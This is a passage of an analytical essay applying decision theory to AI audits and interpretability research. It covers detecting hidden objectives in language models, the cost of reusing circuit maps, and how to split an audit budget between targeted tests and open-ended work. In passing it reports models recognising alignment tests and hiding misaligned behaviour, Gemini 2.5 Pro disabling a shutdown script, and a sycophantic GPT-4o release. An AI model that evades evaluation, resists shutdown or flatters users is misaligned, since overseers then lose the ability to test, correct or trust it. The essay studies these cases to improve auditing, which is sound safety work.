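A model's confessions are also unreliable. Llama 3.3 70B, the basis for most open models of this kind, falsely admitted to four of AuditBench's hidden behaviours when answering 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two newer Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%.

Cooney and colleagues think it is far out of reach for a detector to support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with 95% probability", which they call the "strong hope". They consider it plausible that a detector could be a useful part of a wider audit, which they call the "weak hope". The base example leads to a similar conclusion. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and a 10% false-alarm rate catches 40% of hidden objectives. Alone it has a value of 0, because a negative result still leaves the probability of a hidden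 objective at 6.9%. Used after a negative result from B, it could stop some bad releases, and it would add about 0.4 to the value of the audit if its errors were independent of B's.

### Wrong losses and fragile decisions

The auditor may identify the right dangers and test for them accurately but misestimate the losses. If the true loss from releasing a model with a hidden objective is 300 rather than 100, following B in the original base example has an expected loss of 0.02 × 300 + 0.45 = 6.45, compared with 4.5 for withholding. Following B is worse than withholding once the true loss exceeds about 203, so here the developer can underestimate the loss by a factor of two and still be no worse off for running the test.

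A wrong loss also changes which experiments the auditor runs because, by the theorem of Go and colleagues, information irrelevant to the stated decision has no value. If the travel company counts the money customers lose but not leaked passport numbers, an experiment on leaks will seem worthless however likely a leak is.

*Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Harikumar, Katt and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions that look best under the assumed conditions but turn out badly if the conditions shift a little. In its example, a doctor chooses among three treatments whose results depend on a value that may vary, such as the patient's cholesterol reading. One treatment works best at the recorded value but much worse on either side of it, while another works slightly less well at that value but stays good across the range.

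The ordinary decision-aware rule chooses the data expected to remove the most uncertainty about which action is best. The robust rule first gives each action d the worst utility it could have within a distance ε of the recorded value:

V_d = min U_d(x, a′), over all a′ within ε of a

Here x stands for the variables that stay fixed and a for the one that may shift. The robust best action D* is the one with the highest V_d. The rule then scores an experiment by how much it should reduce uncertainty about D*:

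score = H(D*) − E[H(D* | y)]

where y is the result. When ε is 0, the two rules are the same.

Suppose the auditor knows only that B's detection rate is between 55% and 90%. At the assumed 80%, releasing after a negative result has the lower expected loss, 2.41 compared with 4.88 for withholding. But at 55%, the expected loss from releasing is 5.26, which is higher than the worst case for withholding, 4.94, so the robust choice is to withhold. An auditor following the robust rule would then favour an experiment that narrows the range of possible detection rates.

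In simulations with three possible actions, the researchers tested each method on 5,000 perturbed cases. With ε at 0.3, the ordinary decision-aware rule's performance collapsed. The robust rule had the best average result of the six methods, the best worst-case result and the best average over the worst tenth of cases. Without perturbation, the ordinary rule was the most accurate and ended up the most certain, but it also changed its preferred action more often as data came in. An auditor therefore can't assume that a high-confidence decision would survive a small change in their assumptions.

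Harikumar and colleagues also used patient records to choose among five follow-up times for knee osteoarthritis, with body mass index as the variable that might shift. With ε at 0.7, the robust rule matched or beat the others, and it lost little or nothing when there was no shift. With ε at 20, it did worse than several of the others because it guarded against implausible extremes. The robust rule took about 271 seconds to choose each data point, compared with 163 for the ordinary rule. In a problem with 20 variables, it took 585 seconds, compared with 247.

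An audit is limited mainly because someone must name the variable that may shift and say how far. The auditor can do this for a doubtful detection rate or an uncertain loss, but not for a danger no one has thought of. According to the paper, setting the range too narrow also makes the decision look safer than it is.

### Leaving room for an unknown danger

The auditor can reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "some other danger", without describing it. He still has to assume something about how B would behave on a model with such a danger, and the cautious choice is that it would behave as it does on a clean model. In the table, the probability of a hidden objective stays at 10%, the catch-all's probability comes out of the remaining 90%, and errors in repeats of B are assumed to be independent.

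| Catch-all | Danger after one negative | Lowest level that repeats can reach | When he can release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 1.1% | After one negative |
| 3% | 5.7% | 3.3% | After two negatives |
| 5% | 7.8% | 5.6% | Never |

A catch-all of 3% would have prevented the mistake with D. But the decision depends on whether the auditor chooses 1% or 5%, and he cannot settle that from B's results. He could look at how often earlier models had problems that their audits had not considered, though that record may be a poor guide to a new kind of model. If he sets the catch-all above about 4.3%, no number of negative results from B can justify release.

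The catch-all also gives him little help in choosing experiments, because he can't predict the result of any test from a danger he hasn't described. To make the catch-all more specific, he would need to do some open-ended investigation, which takes time from the targeted tests.

Raising the prior on the listed danger helps less. Suppose the auditor suspects that he has overlooked something and raises the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 13%. After a negative result he puts the danger at 3.2% and still releases the model, so the true expected loss remains 5.135. The extra 3 percentage points did not help because he assumed that B would detect 80% of the added danger. He would withhold the model after a negative result only if he raised the prior above 18%.

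Lowering the test's assumed detection rate works better. If B detects 80% of hidden objectives and 10% of models with D, it detects about 64% of all dangerous models. With a 13% prior and a 64% detection rate, the auditor gets the same 5.7% risk as if he had listed D. But he can only get the 64% figure by guessing how many dangers B cannot detect.

### Tests with different weaknesses

Suppose test C detects 80% of models with D and gives a positive result for 10% of all other models, independently of B. Once D is on the list, B and C are each worth 0 alone, because a negative result from either leaves the danger above the threshold. Together they are worth 1.18, because the expected loss falls from 4.35 to 3.17 if the developer releases the model only when both are negative.

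An auditor who has not listed D would get the same protection if he ran C and withheld the model after any alarm. But his calculation would not justify this, because C provides no evidence about hidden objectives. He would need a separate rule, such as always including a few tests that rely on different kinds of evidence.

The tests need to fail in different ways. Almost all the probes in the bracket experiment failed in the same direction, so running five of them would add much less protection than running five independent tests. A judge that reads the model's reasoning, or a test of its behaviour, is more likely than another probe to catch what the first one misses. More tests also produce more false alarms. If each of five independent tests wrongly flags 10% of clean models, a developer who withholds a model after any alarm will withhold 41% of the clean ones.

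### What a full map can miss

A mapper needs a list of hypotheses too, because expected information gain counts only uncertainty about the mechanisms she has listed. In the base example, she could learn all ten circuit details and whether the model has a hidden objective without learning anything about D. If the developer then released every model without a hidden objective, the expected loss would be lower than the 4.35 from withholding every model, but it would still be 3.0, all of it from D.

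Maps of real networks have similar gaps. A circuit search such as ACDC starts from chosen prompts, so a map built from bookings and grammar questions may leave out whatever produces the wrong drug doses. An SAE may also spread the relevant information across several features or absorb it into another feature. Every connection in the map could then be correct, yet no part of the map would correspond to D.

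Unlike the auditor, the researcher mapping the network examines parts with no known connection to any danger, so she may find D by accident. If her map exposed D in half of the models that have it, the expected loss would fall from 3.0 to 1.5. But she would also have to recognise what she had found, and a component that alters a few numbers in medical answers may not look dangerous. The protection mapping offers against unlisted dangers depends on how often such discoveries happen, and the audits of models with planted behaviours give no estimate of that.

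## What a fuller map is worth beyond one decision

Someone who maps more of a network than a decision requires may find a danger that nobody listed. They may also be able to answer later questions about the model without new experiments. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether these benefits justify the extra work.

### A free and correct map

The best argument for a full map comes from Blackwell's condition. If the result of one experiment is enough to simulate the result of a second, the first is at least as good for every decision. Blackwell also proved that if it is not enough, the second experiment is better for at least one decision.

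Suppose the developer in the base example receives a correct map that shows whether the model has a hidden objective and which of the ten circuit details are true. The developer can use the map to simulate B by drawing a positive result with 80% probability if the model has a hidden objective and 10% if it doesn't, so the map is worth at least as much as B whatever the losses are. For the release decision, the map is worth 4.5 and B is worth 2.05.

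The ten details add nothing to that decision, but they may matter to another. Suppose the developer later considers removing an attention head to make the model faster, and there is a 50% chance that this head carries the name of the destination. Removing the head causes a loss of 10 if it carries the name, and keeping it causes a loss of 2 if it doesn't. Without a map, the developer keeps the head, with an expected loss of 1. With the map, the expected loss is 0, so the map is worth another 1 and B is worth nothing for this decision.

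A map with errors loses this advantage. If the researcher reading it misses 30% of hidden objectives and wrongly flags 10% of clean models, the map is worth only 1.05 for the release decision. B is then the better guide to hidden objectives whatever the losses, because randomly altering some of B's results could imitate the map's verdicts.

Under Blackwell's condition, even a correct map cannot be more informative than the network's own weights, because every test result follows from the weights. A map is useful because people can get answers from it with less work than from the weights. Its value therefore depends on how much work it takes to make, how often it is wrong and how many questions people will use it to answer.

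### How often people must reuse a map

Suppose a full map takes 700 experiments, roughly the minimum for one small circuit in GPT-2 small, and a targeted answer takes 5. If each new version of the model raises 10 questions, targeted work takes 50 experiments per version. For a single version, the map would save experiments only if it answered more than 140 questions.

The comparison changes once the first map exists. If a share r of it still holds for the next version, the researcher has to redo the rest, which takes 700(1 − r) experiments. This is less than targeted work if

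700(1 − r) < 50, which means r > 1 − 50/700 ≈ 0.93

So keeping the map current saves work only if more than about 93% of it carries over. Even then, it takes a long time to save as much work as the first map required.

| Share of the map that carries over | Experiments per update | Versions needed to recover the cost of the map |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 14 |
| 98% | 14 | 20 |
| 95% | 35 | 45 |
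| 93% | 49 | 651 |
| 90% | 70 | Never |

With more questions per version, less of the map has to carry over. At 50 questions the threshold drops to 64%, and at 140 it would be worth making a new map for every version. A large developer whose safety, legal and product teams all have questions about the same model could plausibly reach 50.

These figures assume that the researcher knows which parts have changed. If she doesn't, updating takes much longer. Suppose the map consists of 700 yes-or-no facts, each with an independent 5% chance of having changed. Each fact then has an entropy of 0.286 bits, so she faces about 200 bits of uncertainty and needs at least 200 yes-or-no experiments on average, rather than 35. To update the map with fewer than 50, she would need about 99% of it to carry over. She might be able to find where to look by comparing the old and new weights, which would bring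 the threshold back down.

The auditor can also reuse his work by taking his answers for one version as his prior for the next. If a targeted answer then took 3 experiments instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 93% to about 96%.

### How much carries over between versions

A map seems more likely to stay accurate through further training if it records the algorithm rather than the components that carry it out. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2024 study that followed two circuits, including the one for the task with Mary and John, through 300 billion tokens of training in the Pythia family of open models. The algorithms stayed the same while individual components fluctuated. A researcher could therefore reuse a statement such as "the model copies the name that occurred only once", but might have to search again for the heads that do the copying.

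Sometimes the components stay in place too. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) follows a model with 124 million parameters, trained on one collection of web text and then on a similar one. The paper examines a circuit that predicts "B" after "A" when "A B" has appeared earlier in the text. The five heads that the method identified at the end of the first training phase kept this role throughout the second. This is encouraging, but it concerns one simple circuit in a small model, and developers usually change more between versions than the source of the web text.

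Fine-tuning for a particular task seems to disturb circuits more. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and extracted the circuits for their tasks repeatedly along the way. They measured how far a circuit had moved by adding up the change in every edge's effect:

distance = Σ |effect before − effect after|

They then scaled the result to compare tasks. If one edge's effect falls from 0.8 to 0.1 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the unscaled distance is 1.4, even if the model gives the same answers as before.

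The circuits changed substantially, including on a task about gender that the model already got right more than 85% of the time. Attention components changed much more than MLP components. Chen and colleagues link this to earlier findings that attention handles skills, such as continuing a pattern, while MLP blocks store facts. If so, a map of the facts a model stores should last longer than a map of how it carries out a task. The distance measures changes in strength, not the share of a map that would still be correct, so it isn't directly comparable with 93%.

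*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) tests whether circuits for anchoring transfer between a base model and the version trained to follow instructions. Anchoring is the tendency for a number mentioned earlier to pull an estimate towards it. Circuits found in one version worked far better in the other than random sets of edges did, so training had not built an entirely new pathway. But the smallest circuits, which people find easiest to read, did not always transfer cleanly.

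There is less evidence about SAE features. In the open replication of Anthropic's auditing game, an SAE trained on the ordinary Llama model still had a feature that tracked the planted behaviour in the fine-tuned model. This shows that one feature remained useful after fine-tuning, but not how many others did.

### Predicting a large model's circuit from a small one

A map might also help with a different model. In Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, the researchers start with an importance score for each of the 528 attention heads and MLP blocks in a Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters. A learned matrix converts these into scores for the 700 components of the 3-billion-parameter version. To train the matrix, they run the larger model with every activation replaced by a blend:

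blend = m × clean activation + (1 − m) × corrupted activation

Here m is between 0 and 1 and rises with the component's predicted importance. Training adjusts the matrix until the blended run gives nearly the same predictions as the clean run, with only a few components kept close to their clean values.

The table compares circuits predicted this way with circuits that a standard gradient method found directly in the larger model. For each task, the researchers trained the matrix only on the other five tasks. The score is how much of the model's behaviour a circuit restores, averaged over a range of circuit sizes. A random matrix scores 0.25.

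| Task | Found directly | Predicted from the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Easier science questions | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Harder science questions | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The predicted circuits score higher on average, 0.44 compared with 0.38, but only because of arithmetic, where the direct method did no better than chance. On the other four tasks, the direct method averages 0.44 and the predicted circuits average 0.41. Shao and colleagues also found that transfer weakened when the models differed more in size and was much worse in the Qwen-2.5 family.

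They present small models as a source of useful priors for larger ones, which seems to be about as much as old maps can offer in general. Suppose each of the 700 facts has an 80% chance of holding in the new model. Using the old map as a prior then reduces the minimum number of experiments from 700 to about 505. That would help someone who wanted a full map anyway, but targeted work would still need only 50 experiments.

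### The pragmatic programme

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind explain why they no longer aim for complete reverse-engineering. They choose a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and measure progress on a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for that problem. They try the simplest methods first.

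Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took a pair of prompts that differed in whether they suggested a test, recorded the difference in the model's activations, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. A rate of 0% might have led to a different decision from 8%, and the researchers corrected the result without knowing much about how the model recognised tests.

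In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Nanda's team wanted to know whether this was misaligned behaviour or had a harmless explanation. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations.

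The team also criticises itself for spending much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately without knowing how much accuracy any particular use required. The researchers learned more when they gave SAEs specific tasks. For example, they expected SAE-based classifiers to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda concludes that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but that simpler tools do better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

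This argument is mainly about the time and effort a full map would take. In a companion piece, Google DeepMind researchers say they can have a significant impact without near-complete understanding. They also doubt anyone will reach it soon, partly because networks compensate for damage and SAEs still leave large errors. They want their research to be useful within about ten years and particularly value work that could help within two to five. They do not rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed, and do not ask others to stop trying.

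A supporter of full mapping could reply that in both examples somebody already knew what to investigate. The 0% result was suspicious because it was so sudden, and the disabled script was in plain view. Partial understanding was enough to answer those questions, but it might not have led anyone to ask them.

### The case for complete understanding

Researchers who still aim for full understanding offer two main reasons. The first is that some hypotheses are hard to separate by behaviour, such as whether a model is honest or is scheming to look honest. The second is that full understanding can expose several wrong assumptions at once, like a debugger, while targeted experiments are like finding a bug by making a program print a few values at a time. If these researchers are right, counting 700 one-bit experiments understates what a good mapping tool could deliver for the same effort. But activation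 patching, the standard tool today, is much closer to printing values.

Their other reason is that the understanding can be reused on future models. Those models will differ from current ones, and people who understand why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. The Pythia results partly support this, since the algorithms persisted when the components changed, but they offer less support for reusing detailed wiring diagrams.

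Mapping may also come to take less work. OpenAI researchers have trained small models from scratch to have sparse circuits, and they can explain some simple behaviours with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. The 26 heads in the circuit for Mary and John contain 1,664 attention channels, and the researchers consider the behaviours roughly similar in complexity. If a map took fewer than 50 experiments instead of 700, developers could make a new one for every version. So far, the simple circuits come from models built to be easy to understand, and the researchers still have to show that the method works on models people already use.

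### Uses that nobody foresaw

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, December 2025) answered the pragmatic programme with a story about Venetian glass. Around 1600, the city's glassmakers made spectacle lenses, which were useful and sold well. In 1609, Galileo ground the same glass into a telescope and showed Venice's senators that they could use it to spot ships earlier. He then pointed it at the sky, which had no such practical use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

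A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he was already investigating whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the story. Galileo did not begin by mapping the whole sky, so the example supports research guided by a deep question more than it supports recording everything about a network.

The same disagreement appears in the online discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One commenter argues that nobody can predict the uses of the most important breakthroughs, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin limiting themselves to plans that would work within ten years. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both could be right. Rare breakthroughs can be worth more than all the small improvements together, but people remember the breakthroughs and forget the curiosity-driven research that led nowhere.

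Interpretability has had a few unforeseen successes. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Researchers have also extracted new chess ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Both successes came from partial findings, and neither helped anyone decide whether a model was safe.

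The developer keeps the weights, so an auditor can run five experiments on an unforeseen question when it comes up. The chance of such questions therefore doesn't by itself justify mapping a network in advance. An existing map is more useful than those later experiments when the answer can't wait for them, or when nobody would have thought of the question without the map. The second case is probably more important for safety, because a developer can release a dangerous model without ever asking the right question.

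### Whether people could read the map

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a complete and readable map is possible. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They think it unlikely that anyone could compress the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph. If someone could, the model would probably not need to be so large. A short explanation also leaves out unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

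Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the practical returns so far have been close to zero. In one of their examples, researchers spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the components they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to detect or change properties such as honesty.

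Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. Biologists have not given up on those. Nor does anyone need to hold the whole map in their head, as long as people can look up the part they need. A researcher can look up the relevant circuit to explain why the assistant recommended a certain flight, but to show that nothing in the model ever favours Northway, she also has to rule out every other part of the network.

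Potts largely agrees with the critics about the safety record. He cites the version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it without finding a circuit. If he had to assess a model's risks, he would for now rely on a large programme of adversarial behavioural tests. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects those tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise. His argument for mapping therefore depends on the map being useful later, and on the research taking so long that it has to start before anyone needs the results.

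### When a metric takes the place of understanding

Measuring progress by proxy tasks also carries a risk, because a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it (Goodhart's law). *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the pragmatic programme, warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal. In an example from Google DeepMind, a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

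Other critics go further and argue that work on a model's internals has to compete with simple prompting on the same metric, even though it takes more effort. They expect researchers to continue only the projects that score better than prompting, including some that teach them nothing about the network, and to drop projects that improve understanding without raising the score. This objection depends on findings having uses that no one has foreseen, since a metric can measure a finding's value only for uses that someone has already turned into a test.

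The pragmatic reply is that researchers can design tasks that test understanding. They can plant a hidden objective and see whether an auditor finds it, or predict how an intervention will change the model's behaviour and then try it. Without such tasks, researchers would still face misleading measures. The SAE researchers had no task for much of 2024 and optimised reconstruction error instead.

### Findings that lead to action

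Orgad and colleagues propose that researchers judge interpretability partly by whether it leads to action. They call a finding actionable if it guides a decision that people would not otherwise have made and that serves a goal outside interpretability. This is close to the condition for a result to have value in decision theory. In the base example, a positive result from B would not be actionable, because the developer would withhold the model anyway.

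Their framework rates findings by how precisely they specify an action and how well it has been tested. It doesn't include probabilities or losses, so it can identify a useful finding but not show whether that finding was worth 5 experiments or 700. The problem it addresses is common, though. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer flag them as not actionable enough.

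As one criterion, they suggest testing whether a circuit or feature found in one model can be reused in a model of another size without a new search. If researchers routinely reported the share of circuits and features that carried over, developers could compare it with a threshold such as 93%.

Bau makes the usual objection that nobody knows in advance which findings will lead to action. Orgad and colleagues accept this and do not ask all research to be useful immediately. They cite the early circuit work by Wang, Conmy and their colleagues as proposing no particular action but giving others something to build on. The two sides therefore disagree more about how to judge exploratory research than about whether it should exist.

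### Certifying that a danger is absent

The most ambitious use of a full map would be to prove that a model contains nothing dangerous. Orgad and colleagues argue that developers cannot fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is trying to achieve. They also say that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is a largely unsolved problem, even for models with public weights.

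A developer may not need proof that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose a map covers a share c of the network, reveals every hidden objective in that share, and never raises a false alarm, and that a hidden objective is equally likely to be anywhere in the network. If the map shows no hidden objective, the odds that one exists fall from 1:9 to (1 − c):9. In the base example, the developer can release the model if c is above 55%. For the odds to fall below 1:1000, c would have to be above 99.1%.

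Both figures are probably too low for a real model, because a hidden objective is more likely to be in the part nobody has explained. Researchers usually explain behaviour they can produce on demand, but a model may act on a hidden objective only in rare circumstances. If a danger appears on one prompt in 10,000, an explanation that works for 99.9% of prompts could miss it.

Some researchers therefore aim for proofs about a limited set of inputs. Software engineers can prove that a particular routine handles memory safely, even though they can't prove that a whole web browser will never crash. For the travel assistant, the comparable proof would show that the airline's name never affects the recommendation when a request follows a fixed form and lists at most ten flights. The company could then accept only requests in that form, but it would learn nothing about how the assistant behaves in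 open conversation.

*Certified Circuits* guarantees that a circuit is stable, so researchers who repeat the search on somewhat different data should find much the same circuit. In an image classifier, the certified circuit used about 34% of the network, compared with 70% for an ordinary one, and was more accurate when run alone (0.95 compared with 0.83). This makes the circuit a better explanation of its task, but existing certificates for circuits do not rule out other circuits that do something harmful.

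### How much present explanations cover

Researchers have no agreed way to measure what share of a model's behaviour they can explain. Even supporters of full mapping acknowledge that every current technique scores zero on their strictest measures, so they use less strict ones to track progress.

The studies suggest that coverage is low. According to Shao and colleagues, most circuit searches use models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Orgad and colleagues point out that many of these studies examine only the next token, while people use language models to write long answers. The circuit for Mary and John is one of the best-known explanations in the field, yet it covers one type of sentence in a small model and leaves out the MLP blocks.

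A collection of such circuits would not add up to 55% coverage of a current frontier model, let alone 99.1%. Each circuit explains how a model does one task that a researcher chose, and doesn't show how many other tasks remain unexplained.

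## Dividing a budget between targeted tests and open-ended mapping

Few teams would have the budget to map a whole model, and an auditor who runs only targeted tests may miss a danger like D, which is not on his list. He can compromise between mapping and targeted testing by giving information a value of its own, by judging each test against several possible losses, or by setting aside part of the budget for open-ended work.

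### A price for information

The simplest compromise adds the two scores together:

score(x) = VOI(x) + β × I(θ; y)

Here θ is what the auditor wants to know about the model, and β is how much one bit of that knowledge is worth to him, in units of loss. In the base example, experiment A is better than test B when β is above about 0.53.

*Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) tests this score on three simulated problems in which a sensor takes eight readings before somebody acts. In one, a crew can repair two of six suspected gas leaks. The two real leaks each have a prior probability of only 15%, but missing one would cause more than twice the loss of missing any of the others. This resembles an audit for an unlikely but serious danger. With a β of 5, the average loss from missed leaks was 17, compared with 35 using decision value alone and 52 using information alone. The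 standard errors were between 17 and 27, so 20 simulated runs per method were too few to rank the three with confidence.

The best fixed β was 5 for the leaks, 0.1 for finding a single source and 0 for a version of that task where errors near certain places mattered more. These numbers are hard to compare because the leak losses run into the hundreds, while the single-source losses are fractions of 1. In the single-source task, a β of 5 gave information so much weight relative to the decision value that the results were identical to those from information alone. A developer who switches from counting losses in millions of dollars to counting them in thousands therefore has to multiply β by a thousand.

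Li and colleagues also let β change during the search. It rises when useful information is scarce relative to the expected loss, and falls as the remaining uncertainty shrinks. Of the 27 adaptive settings they tried, 12 came within 5% of the best one for the task, compared with 3 of 15 fixed values. Adapting β this way still requires some tuning, but the tuning can be less precise.

The weighted sum also doesn't direct the auditor toward D. Its information term covers only uncertainty about θ, and he can't include in θ a danger he hasn't thought of. A higher β makes him study more circuit details, but he would find D only if it happened to show up in one of them.

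### Several losses instead of one

If the auditor doubts the stated losses, he can score each test against a class of them. With weights w_j that add up to 1, the average and worst-case scores are

average = Σ w_j × VOI_j(x)
worst case = min_j VOI_j(x)

where VOI_j is the value of the test under the j-th set of losses. Suppose that withholding a clean model might cost 10, 20 or 50, and that he considers each equally likely.

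| Test | Loss of 10 | Loss of 20 | Loss of 50 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6.1 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Strict test | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

He would run B if he went by the average and the strict test if he went by the worst case. The worst-case score is also fragile, because adding a loss of 2 would reduce it to 0 for both tests.

*Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) gives some evidence that the choice of loss matters in practice. On the same prediction task, data chosen for one loss did worse when judged by the other. One loss weighted errors in both directions equally, and the other penalized errors in one direction much more heavily.

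Using a class of losses protects against a wrong estimate of the stakes. General knowledge also counts for something in the scores, since a wide enough class will include decisions that depend on circuit details. But each loss still applies to a listed state of the model, so D again has no effect on the scores.

### A reserve for open-ended work

The third option is to set aside k hours of a budget of N hours for work that doesn't start from a listed danger, such as reading random transcripts or tracing an unexplained part of the network. The total value is then

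V(N − k) + G × q(k)

where V is the value of the best targeted tests that the remaining hours can buy, q(k) is the probability that k hours reveal an unlisted danger, and G is the gain from finding it. Ideally, the last hour would add the same value on either side. Because nobody knows q or G, a team would probably choose a fixed share, such as 20%.

A fixed share of the budget for open-ended mapping doesn't adjust to the model, so it may be too large for a small update to a familiar model and too small for a new kind of model. But the team commits to it before seeing any results. Without that commitment, an auditor who compares the two kinds of work by calculated value will always postpone open-ended mapping, because its calculated value is 0.

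Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly advises researchers to set a time limit on curiosity-driven work and then check their findings on an objective task. The team finds that such work can be very effective but can also disappear down "rabbit holes". In an audit, the check could be whether a finding leads to a new test with a measurable error rate.

### What finding an unlisted danger is worth

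The example with danger D gives a value for G. An auditor who doesn't know about D follows test B, and the true expected loss is 5.135. Suppose open-ended work then shows that D is possible, whether or not this model has it. The auditor adds test C from the earlier example (80% detection of D, 10% false alarms) and recommends release only if both tests are negative.

| The model has | Probability | Mistake | Expected loss |
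|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden objective | 0.10 | Both tests miss it 18% of the time | 1.80 |
| Danger D | 0.03 | Both tests miss it 18% of the time | 0.54 |
| Neither | 0.87 | At least one test flags it 19% of the time | 0.83 |

The total is about 3.17, so learning about D reduces the expected loss by 1.97. Work with a probability q of revealing D is therefore worth about 1.97q, before the cost of the work and of test C. If the work costs 0.5 and C costs 0.2, the auditor pays for C only when he has learned about D, and the work is worthwhile if

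q × (1.97 − 0.2) > 0.5, which means q > 0.28

The gain depends heavily on how likely D is. It is about 0.5q if 1% of models have D and about 4.1q if 6% do.

The 1.97 comes partly from knowing about D and partly from testing for it. If the auditor knew about D but had no test for it, he would recommend withholding the model, with an expected loss of 4.35, which is 0.785 better than before. Running B and C together then saves the other 1.18. In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2013) calls the first part the value of awareness. He proves that, if the best outcome in each state stays the same, the value of awareness and the value of perfect information add up to the same total, whatever other options the decision-maker has.

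Suppose the developer could remove the danger from D by blocking all questions about drug doses, without adding any other loss. Once the auditor knew about D, the developer would be back in the original base example, with an expected loss of 2.45 after B. Awareness would then be worth about 2.69 and perfect information 2.45. Without the block, they are worth 0.785 and 4.35. Each pair adds up to about 5.135. Open-ended work is therefore most useful on its own when the developer has an easy remedy for whatever the auditor finds.

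Quiggin's total starts from the loss of someone who is unaware, and more information can harm that person, as B did here. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that information can have negative value even for someone whose probabilities are correct for every event they are aware of.

The auditor can use the same figures to judge when to move from targeted tests to the reserve. The auditor calculates that perfect information about the hidden objective would be worth 2.45 after one run of B, but only 0.51 after four runs with independent errors. Finding D would still save about 1.9 at that point, so open-ended work with a q of 0.4 would be worth about 0.76, more than any further test for a hidden objective could be.

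### What past surprises can tell an auditor

Estimating q is difficult because the auditor can't calculate how likely he is to find, in a given hour, something he can't describe. He can, however, look at how often earlier work revealed something new.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply an estimator that I. J. Good published and credited to Alan Turing. If n reports describe various defects, and s of those defects appear in exactly one report, then

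probability that the next report describes a new defect ≈ s / n

Defects seen only once are a sign that many others have not yet been seen. If every known defect has turned up repeatedly, there are probably few common ones left to find.

Suppose a developer has 200 user reports of unexpected behaviour in a model, and 12 of the problems appear in only one report each. The estimated chance that the next report reveals a new problem is 12/200, or 6%. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, uses the inverse of this probability to estimate how many more tests the next discovery will take, here about 17. If the auditor read 20 more such reports as his open-ended work, he would have about a 71% chance of finding at least one new problem. But most new problems are minor. If only one in ten is as serious as D, the chance of finding a serious one is about 11%, and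 the work is worth 0.22 rather than 1.40.

The estimate requires a count of how many users met each problem. If the record lists each problem only once, however many users met it, the estimate is 100%. On average, s/n overestimates the truth, but it is not an upper bound in every sample, although Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe it as one. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 0.293 and the truth 0.277, but the estimate was at least as high as the truth in only 53% of samples. The method also assumes that the next report comes from the same population as the earlier ones, which is doubtful when a developer moves to a new model.

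An auditor who has found no dangers can still use the method by counting every type of behaviour, including harmless ones. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the same estimator gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes an error when no earlier test has. For example, if 50 types of behaviour appear only once in 5,000 responses, the chance of a new type on the next prompt is about 1%, and the chance of a new and dangerous type is no higher. This estimate applies only to prompts like the auditor's own, and users may write very different ones. It also doesn't rule out a danger that appears once in 10,000 prompts.

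The record should separate dangers that nobody had considered from known dangers that nobody tested for. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users belongs to the second group. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time but had no deployment evaluation that tracked it. Its other evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. A longer list of targeted tests would have been enough to catch a danger of this kind, so counting it as a discovery would make q look too high.

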